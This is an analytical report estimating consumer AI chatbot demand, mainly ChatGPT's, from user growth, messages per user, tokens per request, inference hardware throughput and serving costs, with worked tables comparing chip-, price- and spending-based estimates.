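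Low barriers also don't explain why some chatbots grew so much faster than others. Anthropic opened Claude to consumers in July 2023, with a free version that ran in a browser. Two years later, Similarweb estimated that Claude's mobile app had about 9 million monthly users, whereas ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch. Claude's app then grew 17-fold in twelve months, although trying it was no easier than before. Low barriers let a service grow quickly once people want it, but something else has to make them want it, such as a better model, publicity or friends who already use it.

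Promotion inside existing products can replace some of that demand. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT needed, because Meta put it in front of people who already used WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta AI grew faster after launch than any other product in the table, but ChatGPT started with no such audience. ChatGPT's growth is therefore better evidence that people went looking for a chatbot, while the totals for Gemini and Meta AI partly measure how many people Google and Meta could already reach.

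### Who joined

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. Chatterji and colleagues found that in the first few months, about 80 percent of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 48 percent. The number of users with typically feminine names must therefore have grown by a factor more than four times as large as the number with typically masculine names did. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) confirms that people with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide.

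The worldwide average combines countries with very different mixes of users. Users with feminine names are well ahead in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while those with masculine names dominate in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. The method excludes names that both men and women use, and OpenAI omits any country where it cannot classify at least half of the active users.

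The evidence on age is weaker. Chatterji and colleagues report that the gap between younger and older users had narrowed somewhat by mid-2025. Their figure for people under 26 is a share of messages, so it may overstate young people's share of users. Both studies exclude anyone who gives an age under 18, so they miss most schoolchildren.

OpenAI finds that the number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, and faster in countries with a low Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. OpenAI mentions its free plan and low-cost Go plan alongside this finding. Its charts plot each region relative to its own level in July 2023, so they show relative growth but not how many people use ChatGPT in each region.

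Poorer countries can have faster relative growth of this kind and still fall further behind. For example, the number of users per 1,000 adults might rise from 2 to 40 in a poor country and from 50 to 300 in a rich one. Use would have grown 20-fold in the poor country and sixfold in the rich one, but the gap between them would have widened from 48 users per 1,000 adults to 260. To tell whether access is becoming more equal, one would need the share of each country's population that used ChatGPT at both dates.

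OpenAI's figures on language are more informative because they include a level as well as a growth rate. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their shares by the largest percentages since July 2023. Their shares also started low, but OpenAI ranked only languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, so these increases still represent many people.

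## How much each user does

As ChatGPT gained users, the average user also sent more messages. Chatterji and colleagues report 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, a 5.8-fold increase. Their user totals are for other months, but if growth was steady between those months, ChatGPT had about 210 million weekly users in June 2024 and 640 million a year later, a threefold increase. On that estimate, messages per weekly user rose from about 2.2 a day to 4.1. The data later began to include visitors without accounts, which makes this comparison less reliable too.

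The level in July 2025 is more certain, at 26 messages a week for each user, or just under four a day. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day* puts the total at about a billion a day around the end of 2024, close to the 1.09 billion that steady growth between the two June totals would give.

These numbers are well over a year old. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users still sent an average of 26 messages each, they would send about 31 billion a week. Whether the average has held depends on how people's use changes after they sign up and how newer users differ from earlier ones.

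### Does use grow with time?

Chatterji and colleagues group users into cohorts by the quarter in which they signed up, then divide each cohort's daily messages by the number of its members who were active that week. Earlier cohorts send more messages per active user than later ones, and the figure has risen within every cohort. They attribute the rise to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

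Another possible explanation for the chart is that light users drop out. Someone who stops using ChatGPT is no longer counted in either the messages or the active users. In an invented cohort of 100 people, 20 send 60 messages a week and 80 send five, for an average of 16. If half of the light users leave, the average among the remaining 60 people rises 46 percent, to about 23, although nobody is sending more messages. Dropout could also explain part of the gap between cohorts, since light users who joined early have had longer to leave.

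But dropout can't be the only cause. A second chart in the same study shows that the earliest cohort's total messages fell somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and then passed their old peak. Because a cohort gains no new members, some of these people must have come back or started sending more.

According to a less favourable reading of the study on Slashdot, long-term users' activity had been flat since June 2025 and almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. But a plateau that starts in June is hard to interpret, because many ChatGPT users are students, who are on holiday in the summer.

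OpenAI has since published figures that follow users from the day they signed up. Six months after creating an account, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data cover a 0.1 percent sample of users who signed up between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months by then, so the six-month figures come from about the first six weeks of sign-ups.

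OpenAI compares each user's messages over the latest 28 days with those in the first 28 days after sign-up. It excludes anyone who sent nothing in the first period, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. Leaving out people who never used their accounts overstates how much the average new account is used, but doesn't affect growth. The exclusion also removes people who started late, whose use can only have risen, so it biases the 50 percent figure slightly downward.

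People who started at once and later stopped matter more. In its description of the sample, OpenAI does not say whether the average still counts them, with zero messages. If it does, a 50 percent rise despite them is strong evidence that people's use grows over time. If the average includes only people who are still active, it has the same weakness as the cohort chart.

The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so the total can never fall. It will rise steadily for someone who tries one new kind of task each month but otherwise asks only for recipes.

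Microsoft's data, by contrast, show very little change in how people used its chatbot, Bing Copilot. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 new users between April and September 2024, leaving out everyone who had used it in the previous three months. They divided each person's active days into four equal stretches and compared the first with the last. The last stretch had about 10 to 30 percent fewer different purposes and subjects than the first. This is compatible with OpenAI's doubling only because OpenAI's count is cumulative.

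Across all Copilot users, messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold over the six months, but among people active on 11 to 25 days the number fell slightly. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the overall rise to new users whose habits differed from those of earlier ones. The heaviest users also stood out from the start rather than becoming heavy users gradually.

OpenAI's data show use per person rising and Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data do not, but the two differ in what they measure as well as in service and period. Hicke and Tomlinson look at what people do on the days when they are active. If someone went from using Copilot once a week to using it every day, with the same kind of conversation each time, the Copilot data would show no change, while OpenAI's measure would show a sevenfold increase. Most plausibly, people are coming back more often without changing much about what they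 do.

If people send more messages as they build up a habit, messages per user can go on rising after the number of users has levelled off. A service that doubles its users every year always has a large share of newcomers, who send relatively few messages. When sign-ups slow, a larger share of users has been there long enough to form a habit, which would raise the average.

### What people ask for

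Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Unlike the trends in Copilot, this shift came mainly from existing users. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share rose in much the same way among the earliest sign-ups as among all users.

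The share of use that is for work is a poor indicator of computing load, since a hard homework problem can take far more computation than an office email. Topics are more informative. The last column of the table assumes that total messages grew fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, slightly less than Chatterji and colleagues report.

| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share in July 2025 | Approximate growth in messages |
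|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3-fold |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 5-fold |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 9-fold |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2-fold |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 18-fold |

Requests for information often lead to a web search, which can turn a ten-word question into an input of thousands of tokens. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search-like queries now equal about a fifth of Google's volume, but it has not explained how it compared the two (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

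Users also make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of Alex Kantrowitz's interview with Adam Fry. That is about 1.25 per weekly user. A message that asks for a picture counts the same as one that asks for a synonym, so message totals don't measure the extra computing that images require.

According to the interview, ChatGPT also has 250 million weekly voice users, about a fifth of the total. The figure includes dictation, which produces a text message much like a typed one. Google reports that 63 percent of Gemini app users talk to it directly (Southern, 2026, *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people spent 4.35 minutes a day on a text version of ChatGPT, 5.56 on a version with a neutral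 voice and 6.16 on one with a more engaging voice. Voice therefore seems to lengthen use, but minutes are a poor guide to tokens because people read much faster than they can listen.

Reasoning models write out a working before they answer, and the user may see only a short reply. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. The share of its tokens that went through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. (This counts everything these models read and wrote, not just the working.)

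With agents, the number of messages no longer indicates the number of requests, since a single message can set off dozens. In OpenAI's business data, the programming agent Codex produced 64 percent of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The share among consumers is probably much lower, but the public data on personal accounts are not enough to confirm this, because they leave out Codex and, as OpenAI warns, probably under-represent technical uses. The share of technical help in the table may have fallen because programmers were moving from the chat window to dedicated tools, as Chatterji and colleagues suggest.

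### How long a request is

OpenAI does not publish the number of tokens in a typical ChatGPT request, so the best evidence comes from platforms that mainly serve developers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average input on OpenRouter, one such platform, grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average output grew from about 150 to 400. Epoch AI cites their study for an output of around 800 tokens, but the figure in the study is about 400.

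Data from a second platform support the lower number. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed every text request to a cloud platform for AI models between April 2025 and April 2026. The 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.52 trillion output tokens, an average of about 5,850 input and 410 output tokens per request.

The earlier turns of a conversation can make up most of the input. Suppose someone types 50 tokens at a time and gets replies of 300 tokens. The first request has an input of 50 tokens, and the tenth has 3,200 because it includes the nine earlier messages and their replies. Over the ten requests, the person types 500 tokens and the model processes 16,250. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the total input, though providers can store and reuse some of the earlier computation.

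Coding agents have even longer inputs. Epoch AI puts their average at around 25,000 tokens a request and mentions sessions that reach several hundred thousand. On OpenRouter, programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens and account for most of the growth in input length. Other requests have stayed about the same length since spring 2025, when OpenRouter began to record categories. OpenRouter's fourfold growth may therefore not apply to ChatGPT, where only 4.2 percent of messages concern programming. An ordinary ChatGPT message probably involves fewer than 6,000 tokens, unless it triggers a web search or comes late in a long conversation.

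Agents tend to lengthen a request's input, while reasoning models lengthen its output. In Nixon and colleagues' data, MiniMax-M2.5, a model popular for coding, receives long inputs and produces short outputs, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produces long ones. The median output on the platform fell from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred by the end of the year. Whether outputs get longer or shorter therefore depends on which kind of use is growing.

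An agent that took 40 steps to complete a task, with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output at each step, would use 1.04 million tokens to respond to a single message. A chat message with 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output uses 6,400, so the agent's task would use about as many tokens as 160 chat messages.

These averages hide a very uneven spread. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) explains that most requests are fairly modest in length, but a long tail of requests is much larger. It proposes drawing request sizes from a distribution instead of multiplying the number of requests by a single typical size. Multiplying by the median would leave out most of the load from the tail. The mean gives the right total for past requests, but it can change quickly if the tail grows.

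### How much of the load comes from heavy users

The same problem arises with users. The following numbers are invented, and describe one week on a service with 100 users:

| Users | Requests each | Tokens per request | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light users | 10 | 2,000 | 1.8 million |
| 9 regular users | 100 | 5,000 | 4.5 million |
| 1 user with agents | 1,000 | 26,000 | 26 million |

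The average is 323,000 tokens per user, but the median is 20,000. The person in the bottom row accounts for 80 percent of the load. Adding 100 light users would double the number of users but raise the load by 6 percent. If one of the existing light users instead took up agents as heavily as the person in the bottom row, the load would rise by 80 percent with no new users.

Consumer use is clearly skewed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days on which people used Copilot roughly follows a power law, with many people active on a few days and a long tail of frequent users. The frequent users also held more conversations on each active day and sent more messages in each conversation, so total use varies even more than the number of active days. In the randomised ChatGPT experiment, a small number of participants chatted for much longer each day than the rest.

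The most extreme figures come from businesses and developers. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of cloud traffic, found that 29 of the 2,412 clients using one model sent 90 percent of its requests. But a client can be a company whose app serves thousands of people, so this is weak evidence about individual use. The 314,970 users in Nixon and colleagues' data averaged about 19,400 requests each over the year, although most sent relatively few. The researchers suspect that many of the heaviest users are automated programs. The timing supports this, because when a user sent several requests to the same model, about half followed the previous one within a tenth of a second, faster than anyone can type.

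Among OpenAI's business customers, firms in the top tenth by AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user in June as firms in the middle tenth (Capelouto, 2026, *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*), up from 2.6 times in January. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. If each message used 6,400 tokens, the average ChatGPT user in July 2025 used about 24,000 tokens a day, a thousandth as much.

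None of these sources gives the share of consumer tokens that goes to the heaviest users, but the sevenfold gap in reasoning tokens that OpenAI found between Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile and the median allows a rough estimate for one kind of use. Assume that use is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve is then σ = ln 7 / 1.645 ≈ 1.18, and the share of all use that comes from the heaviest users is

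share = 1 − Φ(z − σ)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is 1.645 for the top 5 percent of users and 1.282 for the top 10 percent. The top 5 percent would account for about a third of reasoning tokens and the top 10 percent for nearly half. The true shares could well be higher, because a lognormal curve may understate the most extreme users. Including free users, most of whom probably reason with the model very little, would make the distribution more uneven still.

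Agents could concentrate token use much further. About 35 million people use Codex and ChatGPT Work each week, roughly 3 percent of ChatGPT's total. If each used about 33 times as many tokens as an ordinary user, they would account for half of all tokens. An ordinary user sends 26 messages a week at 6,400 tokens each, so 33 times as much is about 5.5 million tokens a week, or about five of the 40-step tasks described above.

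## How a request turns into demand for chips

Two requests with the same number of tokens can need very different amounts of computing. The amount depends on how many of the tokens the model reads and how many it writes, how much text it has to take into account, and how many other people are using the same chips at once. Epoch AI works through the process for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded Hopper, the generation of the H100.

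### Calculation and data movement

To process a token, a chip has to do arithmetic with the model's weights, and before that it has to move the weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI counts the arithmetic like this:

operations per token = 2 × active weights + 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

The first term counts two operations for every weight the model activates. Kimi K2.6 activates 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, so this term comes to 64 billion operations. The second term covers attention, which compares each token with the text before it. The model's design fixes the number of layers, the number of comparisons in each layer (the "heads") and the sizes dₖ and dᵥ of the lists of numbers involved. Only the context length, the amount of text the model must take into account, changes from one request to the next.

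Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a typical chatbot reply at around 100 trillion operations. An H100 can perform almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so if arithmetic were the only constraint it could produce about twenty replies a second, and some 1,500 H100s could have answered every message that ChatGPT's consumer users sent in June 2025. No provider gets anywhere near this, mainly because chips spend so much of their time moving data. Epoch AI therefore uses a simple rule:

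time = max(calculation time, data-movement time)

It takes the longer of the two times instead of their sum because a chip can load the weights for the next layer while still calculating the current one.

Inference has two stages with different limits. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and calculation limits the speed. The rack takes about 1 millisecond to do the calculations for an 8,000-token prompt. Moving Kimi's 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack can do this once for many users. With 100 such prompts, calculation takes 100 milliseconds, while moving the weights still takes about one.

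The second stage, decode, produces the reply. Each output token depends on the one before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time, and the rack has to move the 500 gigabytes again for each one. For a 1,000-token reply, moving the data takes 868 milliseconds, while the calculation for one user takes about half a millisecond. Data movement therefore limits the speed of decode, and most of the rack's arithmetic capacity would sit idle if it served only one person.

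Prefill also produces a stored context, which engineers call the KV cache. It holds intermediate results for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it adds a token. For an 8,000-token prompt, Kimi's stored context takes up about 280 megabytes, several thousand times as much as the text itself. During decode, the rack has to read the stored context for every new token, and because each user's conversation is different, it can't share this work across users.

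### Serving many users at once

Batching means running many users' requests through the model together, so that one trip through the weights yields a token for each of them. Providers also use the idle arithmetic capacity during decode to start on other users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. With both in place, Epoch AI calculates the time in milliseconds for B simultaneous users, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, as

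cycle time ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

throughput = B × output length ÷ cycle time

A single user would get 1,000 tokens in about 870 milliseconds, or 1,150 tokens a second. With 100 users, the cycle takes only 6 percent longer, but the rack produces 109,000 tokens a second. Throughput levels off at 667,000 tokens a second with about 870 users, the point described earlier where calculation becomes the limit.

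Real machines do worse than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found the best fit with chips running at 65 percent of their stated calculating speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed, plus a 5-millisecond delay at each step. After these corrections and an allowance for speculative decoding (explained below), it estimates that the rack produces 400,000 output tokens a second.

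The test runs come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures the performance of AI hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* gives results for Kimi's previous version, which seems to have the same structure:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Output tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 231 | 141 |
| 32 | 1,230 | 97 |
| 512 | 6,885 | 49 |
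| 4,096 | 12,576 | 36 |

Between the top and bottom rows, each chip's output rises 54-fold, while each user's reply comes about four times more slowly. A provider can get many more tokens from the same chips by making users wait longer, and a provider that promises fast replies has to buy more chips to serve the same number of tokens. A later SemiAnalysis comparison, *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, shows the cost of a token on the GB200 rising twelvefold as the speed for each user goes from 64 to 141 tokens a second.

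The best result in the table amounts to about 100,000 output tokens a second for a full rack, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure of 400,000. SemiAnalysis ran this test without speculative decoding, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI also notes that the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so its figure is an extrapolation. The measured number is therefore the safer guide to what a provider could expect in spring 2026.

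### Why long contexts cut throughput

When a prompt is sixteen times as long, the model has sixteen times as many tokens to process, and each token takes sixteen times as much attention arithmetic because the model compares it with sixteen times as many others. The attention work in prefill therefore grows 256-fold, while the work with the weights grows only sixteenfold. For short prompts, the work with the weights makes up most of the total, so the faster growth of attention has little effect on the total.

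Epoch AI estimates that increasing the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts the number of output tokens the world's Blackwell chips can produce by a factor of 3.3, slightly more than the 2.9-fold increase in total tokens per request. Attention becomes the main computing load only at 128,000 tokens. Long contexts also reduce the benefit of batching, because computation becomes the limit with fewer users. At 25,000 input tokens, the rack stops gaining from extra users beyond about 130, instead of 870.

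These estimates treat every request as new. But an agent's fortieth step repeats nearly all the text of its thirty-ninth, and a provider that has stored the earlier context can skip most of the prefill. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its service in February 2025, and according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), 56 percent of the 608 billion input tokens were already in storage. Epoch AI's long-context figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for agents, though decode still has to read the long stored context for every token.

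### How efficiency gains lower the load

Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next several tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own output, so each correct prediction saves a pass through its weights. Epoch AI estimates a speedup of about threefold for decode and 1.6- to twofold overall, because prefill gets no faster. Other methods divide the work differently, for example by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, each set up for its own bottleneck. Designers can also build models that activate only some of their weights for each token. If Kimi K2.6 activated all its weights for every token, the first term of the formula would be about 31 times as large.

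Google has published the best evidence on how much such changes add up to in a consumer service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the energy used for the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. Improvements to the models account for a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier accounts for a further factor of 1.4. The median would barely change if very long requests became more common, and energy is only a proxy for chip time. Even with a generous allowance for both limitations, a service could have grown to several times as many users in that year without needing more chips for ordinary text messages.

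Hardware makers' claims need more care. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) explains that Nvidia got the 50x figure by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed for each user by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. The fivefold gain is the relevant one for forecasting how many tokens a power supply can support. The report's more useful figure comes from SemiAnalysis' tests, in which better software alone doubled the throughput of the same chips at some reply speeds between October 2025 and February 2026.

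Providers have generally not used these savings to buy fewer chips. Ostrovsky observes that larger models, and the extra demand created by their better abilities, have more than offset the energy savings. Forecasters will get a number that is far too low if they apply Google's 33-fold improvement to future use but assume that people will keep sending the same messages to the same kind of model.

### One estimate by three routes

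The computing needed to answer ChatGPT's consumer messages in 2025 can be estimated from the chips needed to process the tokens, the price of the tokens, or OpenAI's spending. No source publishes the three estimates below, which are simple arithmetic on published inputs. Chatterji and colleagues count 2.63 billion messages a day in late June, which can serve as the daily average for 2025 because it is the middle of the year.

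Suppose each message leads to 800 tokens of output, the average that Epoch AI cites for requests on OpenRouter, and eight times as much input. This is probably high, because requests in Nixon and colleagues' data averaged only about 410 output tokens. The total would be 24 million output tokens a second. At 400,000 a second per rack, 61 racks could handle this. They would hold about 4,400 chips, equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a rental price of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 in August 2025, so the racks would cost $127 million a year.

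Kimi's list prices per million tokens are $0.95 for input, $0.16 for input it has already stored and $4.00 for output. A page that Kimi updated in October 2026 shows the same prices. At these rates, the output of one message would cost 0.32 cents and its 6,400 input tokens 0.61 cents. For 2.63 billion messages a day, the bill would be $8.9 billion a year. If 56 percent of the input were already stored, as at DeepSeek, the bill would fall to $6.2 billion.

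Epoch AI's documentation puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion. About half went to research and development, which leaves roughly $8 billion for serving users. At the August 2025 price of $1.30 an hour for an H100, that would rent about 700,000 H100s for a year.

| Starting point | Annual cost | Cost compared with the chip estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (Epoch AI's modelled rack) | $0.13 billion | 1 |
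| Prices (Kimi K2.6) | $6.2–8.9 billion | 49–70 |
| Spending (OpenAI) | about $8 billion | 63 |

OpenAI's cost of serving its models is fairly well established. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates it at $8.8 billion, based on the company's revenue and a reported gross margin of 33 percent. TechSpot reports a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. That figure is a looser check, because cost of revenue can include things other than computing, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted some of the cost of free users as marketing.

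The price and spending estimates agree partly by luck, because two differences between them happen to be of similar size. Kimi's prices include whatever profit its maker, Moonshot, earns, which raises the price estimate. OpenAI's bill covers business customers, pictures and, for some users, much larger models, none of which the price estimate includes.

The chip and price estimates differ by a factor of up to 70 for the same tokens from the same model. On Epoch AI's modelled rack, a million tokens, input and output together, cost about 2 cents, while Kimi charges $1.29 for the same mix. Epoch AI also guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, which is hard to reconcile with the 2-cent estimate unless Moonshot's machines perform much worse than the modelled rack. Measured costs fall between the two figures. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* puts the cost at 11 cents per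 million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens a second. The list price is about twelve times that.

### Why the chip estimate is so low

Business use explains only a small part of the gap between the chip estimate and OpenAI's bill. Sevilla and colleagues attribute $4.5 billion of the roughly $8 billion bill to paying customers, including businesses, and about $4 billion to people who use ChatGPT for free. The free users' share alone is more than thirty times the chip estimate, even though that estimate also covers subscribers' messages.

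Some of this comes from how well machines perform in practice rather than in a model. DeepSeek's figures describe a working service, which produced 168 billion output tokens in the 24 hours on an average of 227 machines with eight H800 chips each (the H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That is about 1,070 output tokens a second per chip. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, ChatGPT's 800-token replies would have cost about $400 million a year, three times the chip estimate. Using SemiAnalysis' measured throughput for the GB200 rack instead of Epoch AI's model multiplies the chip estimate by four. These two quite different sources suggest that the estimate is three or four times too low, even before accounting for differences between ChatGPT and Kimi.

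OpenAI also ran many older chips in 2025, and these can be much slower, especially with big models. At 50 tokens a second for each user, DeepSeek R1 handles 1,779 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's B300, 982 on the older H200 and only 74 on the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. The H100 and H200 have the same calculating speed, and both count as one H100-equivalent. Memory probably explains the thirteenfold difference between them. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, too little for a model with about 670 billion weights in 8-bit format, while eight H200s have more than 1,100.

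The age of a provider's chips, though, affects how many it needs more reliably than it affects the cost of serving a model. The H200 and the newer B300 both serve R1 for about 35 cents per million tokens, because the B300 costs nearly twice as much per hour. DeepSeek also got far more output from chips of the H100's generation than SemiAnalysis did, by spreading the model over many machines and accepting a speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user.

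No provider can keep its chips fully busy around the clock. DeepSeek needed 278 machines at its busiest, 23 percent more than its average. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reprints DeepSeek's account, describes how DeepSeek used spare machines for research and training at night, so its serving costs leave out most of the idle time. Elsworth and colleagues explain that Google keeps machines in reserve for sudden traffic and breakdowns. When they counted only the energy that most earlier studies had measured, a Gemini prompt used 0.10 watt-hours. Including idle machines, supporting hardware and cooling raised the figure to 0.24.

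ChatGPT's models were probably larger than Kimi as well. OpenAI has not published the number of active weights in GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model for much of 2025. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Epoch AI assumed about 100 billion in its 2025 energy estimate. That is three times as many as Kimi has, so GPT-4o would need about three times the arithmetic per token for short texts.

The 800 tokens per message also exclude most of what a reasoning model writes before it answers. If one message in ten triggered 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the average output would double. Pictures and video are not in the estimate either. Sevilla and colleagues roughly estimate that Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, cost $250 million to run in late 2025, based on 330 million ten-second videos. They treat that as minor compared with OpenAI's total, but it is twice the chip estimate for a year of ChatGPT's text.

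The gap between the chip estimate and the cost of free users can be closed without extreme assumptions. Factors of four for measured throughput, three for larger models, 1.3 for spare capacity and two for reasoning and images multiply to 31, which is about the ratio between the two figures. Only the throughput factor rests on measurements that nearly match this case, and other combinations could also close the gap.

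A figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests a different split. He wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, according to Elsworth and colleagues. At 2.63 billion messages a day, that averages 37 megawatts, four times what the 61 racks would draw. But OpenAI had 600 megawatts of computing at the end of 2024 and 1,900 a year later, so in mid-2025 it probably had around 500 for serving users. If Altman's figure is complete, larger models and reasoning explain little of the gap, and most of it must come from idle capacity and work other than consumer messages. However, Altman did not say what the figure includes, as Elsworth and colleagues point out.

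Profit margins matter mostly for the price estimate. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52 percent at the end of 2024 to 70 percent in October 2025. The computing cost behind each dollar of revenue therefore fell from 48 cents to 30 cents. Using the older margin to convert October 2025 prices or revenue into chips would overstate the number of chips by 60 percent. Cloud companies take a margin too. SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 an hour in July 2026, well below the $3.30 that renters paid a year earlier, although part of that difference may reflect falling prices.

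### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 61 racks and changes one assumption at a time. The rows for long inputs use 1,000 tokens of output and scale the rack's throughput by Epoch AI's capacity estimates. The row for larger models assumes throughput falls in proportion to the active weights.

| Assumption | Racks needed |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 61 |
| 400 output tokens per message, with half the input | 30 |
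| Three times as many active weights | 180 |
| Measured throughput, 36 tokens a second for each user | 240 |
| Measured throughput, 50 tokens a second for each user | 660 |
| 25,000 tokens of input for every message | 250 |
| 128,000 tokens of input for every message | 3,000 |
| 1 percent of messages start a 40-step agent task | 160 |

Context length changes the estimate most, though nobody expects every chat message to carry 128,000 tokens. The last row shows a more realistic case of the same effect. If one message in a hundred set off an agent that took 40 steps with 25,000 tokens of input each, the number of racks needed would rise more than two and a half times, with no change in the number of users or messages. Reusing stored contexts would reduce this increase considerably. The speed and efficiency of the machines have the second-largest effect, but outsiders can hardly observe them.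 Reply length, which people tend to ask about first, has a smaller effect than either.

The price estimate is sensitive to different assumptions, especially the number of input tokens per message. Two-thirds of the $8.9 billion is for input, most of which users didn't type. With 1,000 input tokens per message instead of 6,400, the estimate would fall to $4 billion.

The number of users does little to narrow the estimate. Divided among the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in July 2025, OpenAI's cost for the year would be 18 cents per person by the chip estimate and more than $11 by its actual spending. A forecaster who knew only the number of users, and made reasonable-looking assumptions about everything else, could have produced a figure anywhere in that range or outside it.

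Growth is a little easier to estimate than the level, because a constant error cancels out. OpenAI's cost of revenue rose 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $2.65 billion to the $7.5 billion that TechSpot reports. Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled and messages grew 5.8-fold. User growth was therefore quite close to cost growth, while message growth was about twice as large. But users and costs grew at similar rates only because the average user sent more messages while the cost per message fell, and these changes happened to offset each other. With the same tripling of users, costs could have stayed flat if efficiency had improved faster, or risen tenfold if people had moved to agents more quickly.

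## How much capacity there is, and whether demand outruns it

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has published its total computing capacity for several years in a row. It reports capacity as electrical power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into chips. The table shows both alongside the number of weekly ChatGPT users.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Weekly users | Watts per user | H100-equivalents per 1,000 users |
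|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | just over 100 million | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 300–350 million | 1.7–2.0 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 850 million | 2.2 | 2.1 |

(The last user figure is interpolated between October 2025 and February 2026.) Power per user stayed at about two watts while the number of users grew about eightfold, but it isn't a constant that a forecaster can rely on.

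### From gigawatts to chips

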